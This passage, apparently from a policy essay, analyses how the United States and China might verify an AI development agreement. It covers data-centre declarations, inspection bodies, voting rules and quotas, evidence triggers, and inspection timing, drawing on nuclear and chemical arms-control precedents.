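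China would probably accept managed access at commercial data centres if the inspectors came from an international body and American companies had the same obligations. It has accepted a similar arrangement in its chemical industry since 1997. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites Xi's call for "technological monitoring" and early warning systems at the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI, but Xi did not say that foreigners should do the monitoring.

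The United States has more experience admitting a rival's inspectors than China does, but it may have less reason to want this agreement. Daley warns that if a lead in AI could bring a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have no incentive to give its rival early warning. However, American officials also worry that China would continue if the United States slowed down, which Vice President JD Vance gave as a reason for doubting whether the country should pause dangerous AI development. Verification would address that worry directly.

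Washington would probably list its commercial data centres, since companies advertise many of them, but try to leave out those that do military or intelligence work. It kept a similar national security exception in its nuclear safeguards. China would then demand the same exception, and each side would have to worry that the other was running its largest models on military computers. Counting the chips or monitoring the power supply from outside the sites might give some reassurance.

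The two countries are furthest apart on who should inspect. China's record suggests it would prefer an international body, but the Trump administration has rejected anything resembling global control of AI. The United States has usually preferred to send its own inspectors to check its main rival, and China has never agreed to that. Daley proposes a technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments. It would compare records of chip use with the declarations and request managed access if they did not match.

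Such a body could not copy the voting rule that China accepted in the nuclear test ban. It would have only two members, so the accused country could block any inspection that needed a vote to approve it, and the accuser could force through any inspection that needed a vote to stop it. A fixed annual quota of inspections would avoid this problem, and China already accepts one in its border agreements, but the two countries could still disagree about the number. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

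Negotiators would also have to decide what evidence could justify a search of an undeclared site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings from a shared monitoring network to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This is close to China's position in the test ban talks, where it tried to exclude American intelligence as evidence. But a hidden data centre would have no shared monitors inside it, so the best evidence might come from American satellites or informants. Washington would be unlikely to give up the right to use that evidence.

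The search would also have to happen quickly. In 1996 China wanted up to 24 days between a request and the inspectors' arrival, which is more than a quarter of a 90-day training run. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's time limits, inspectors would get into the suspected site in about five days. If they arrived after the run had ended, the country could already have copied the model to other computers, and shutting down the site would not undo the breach.
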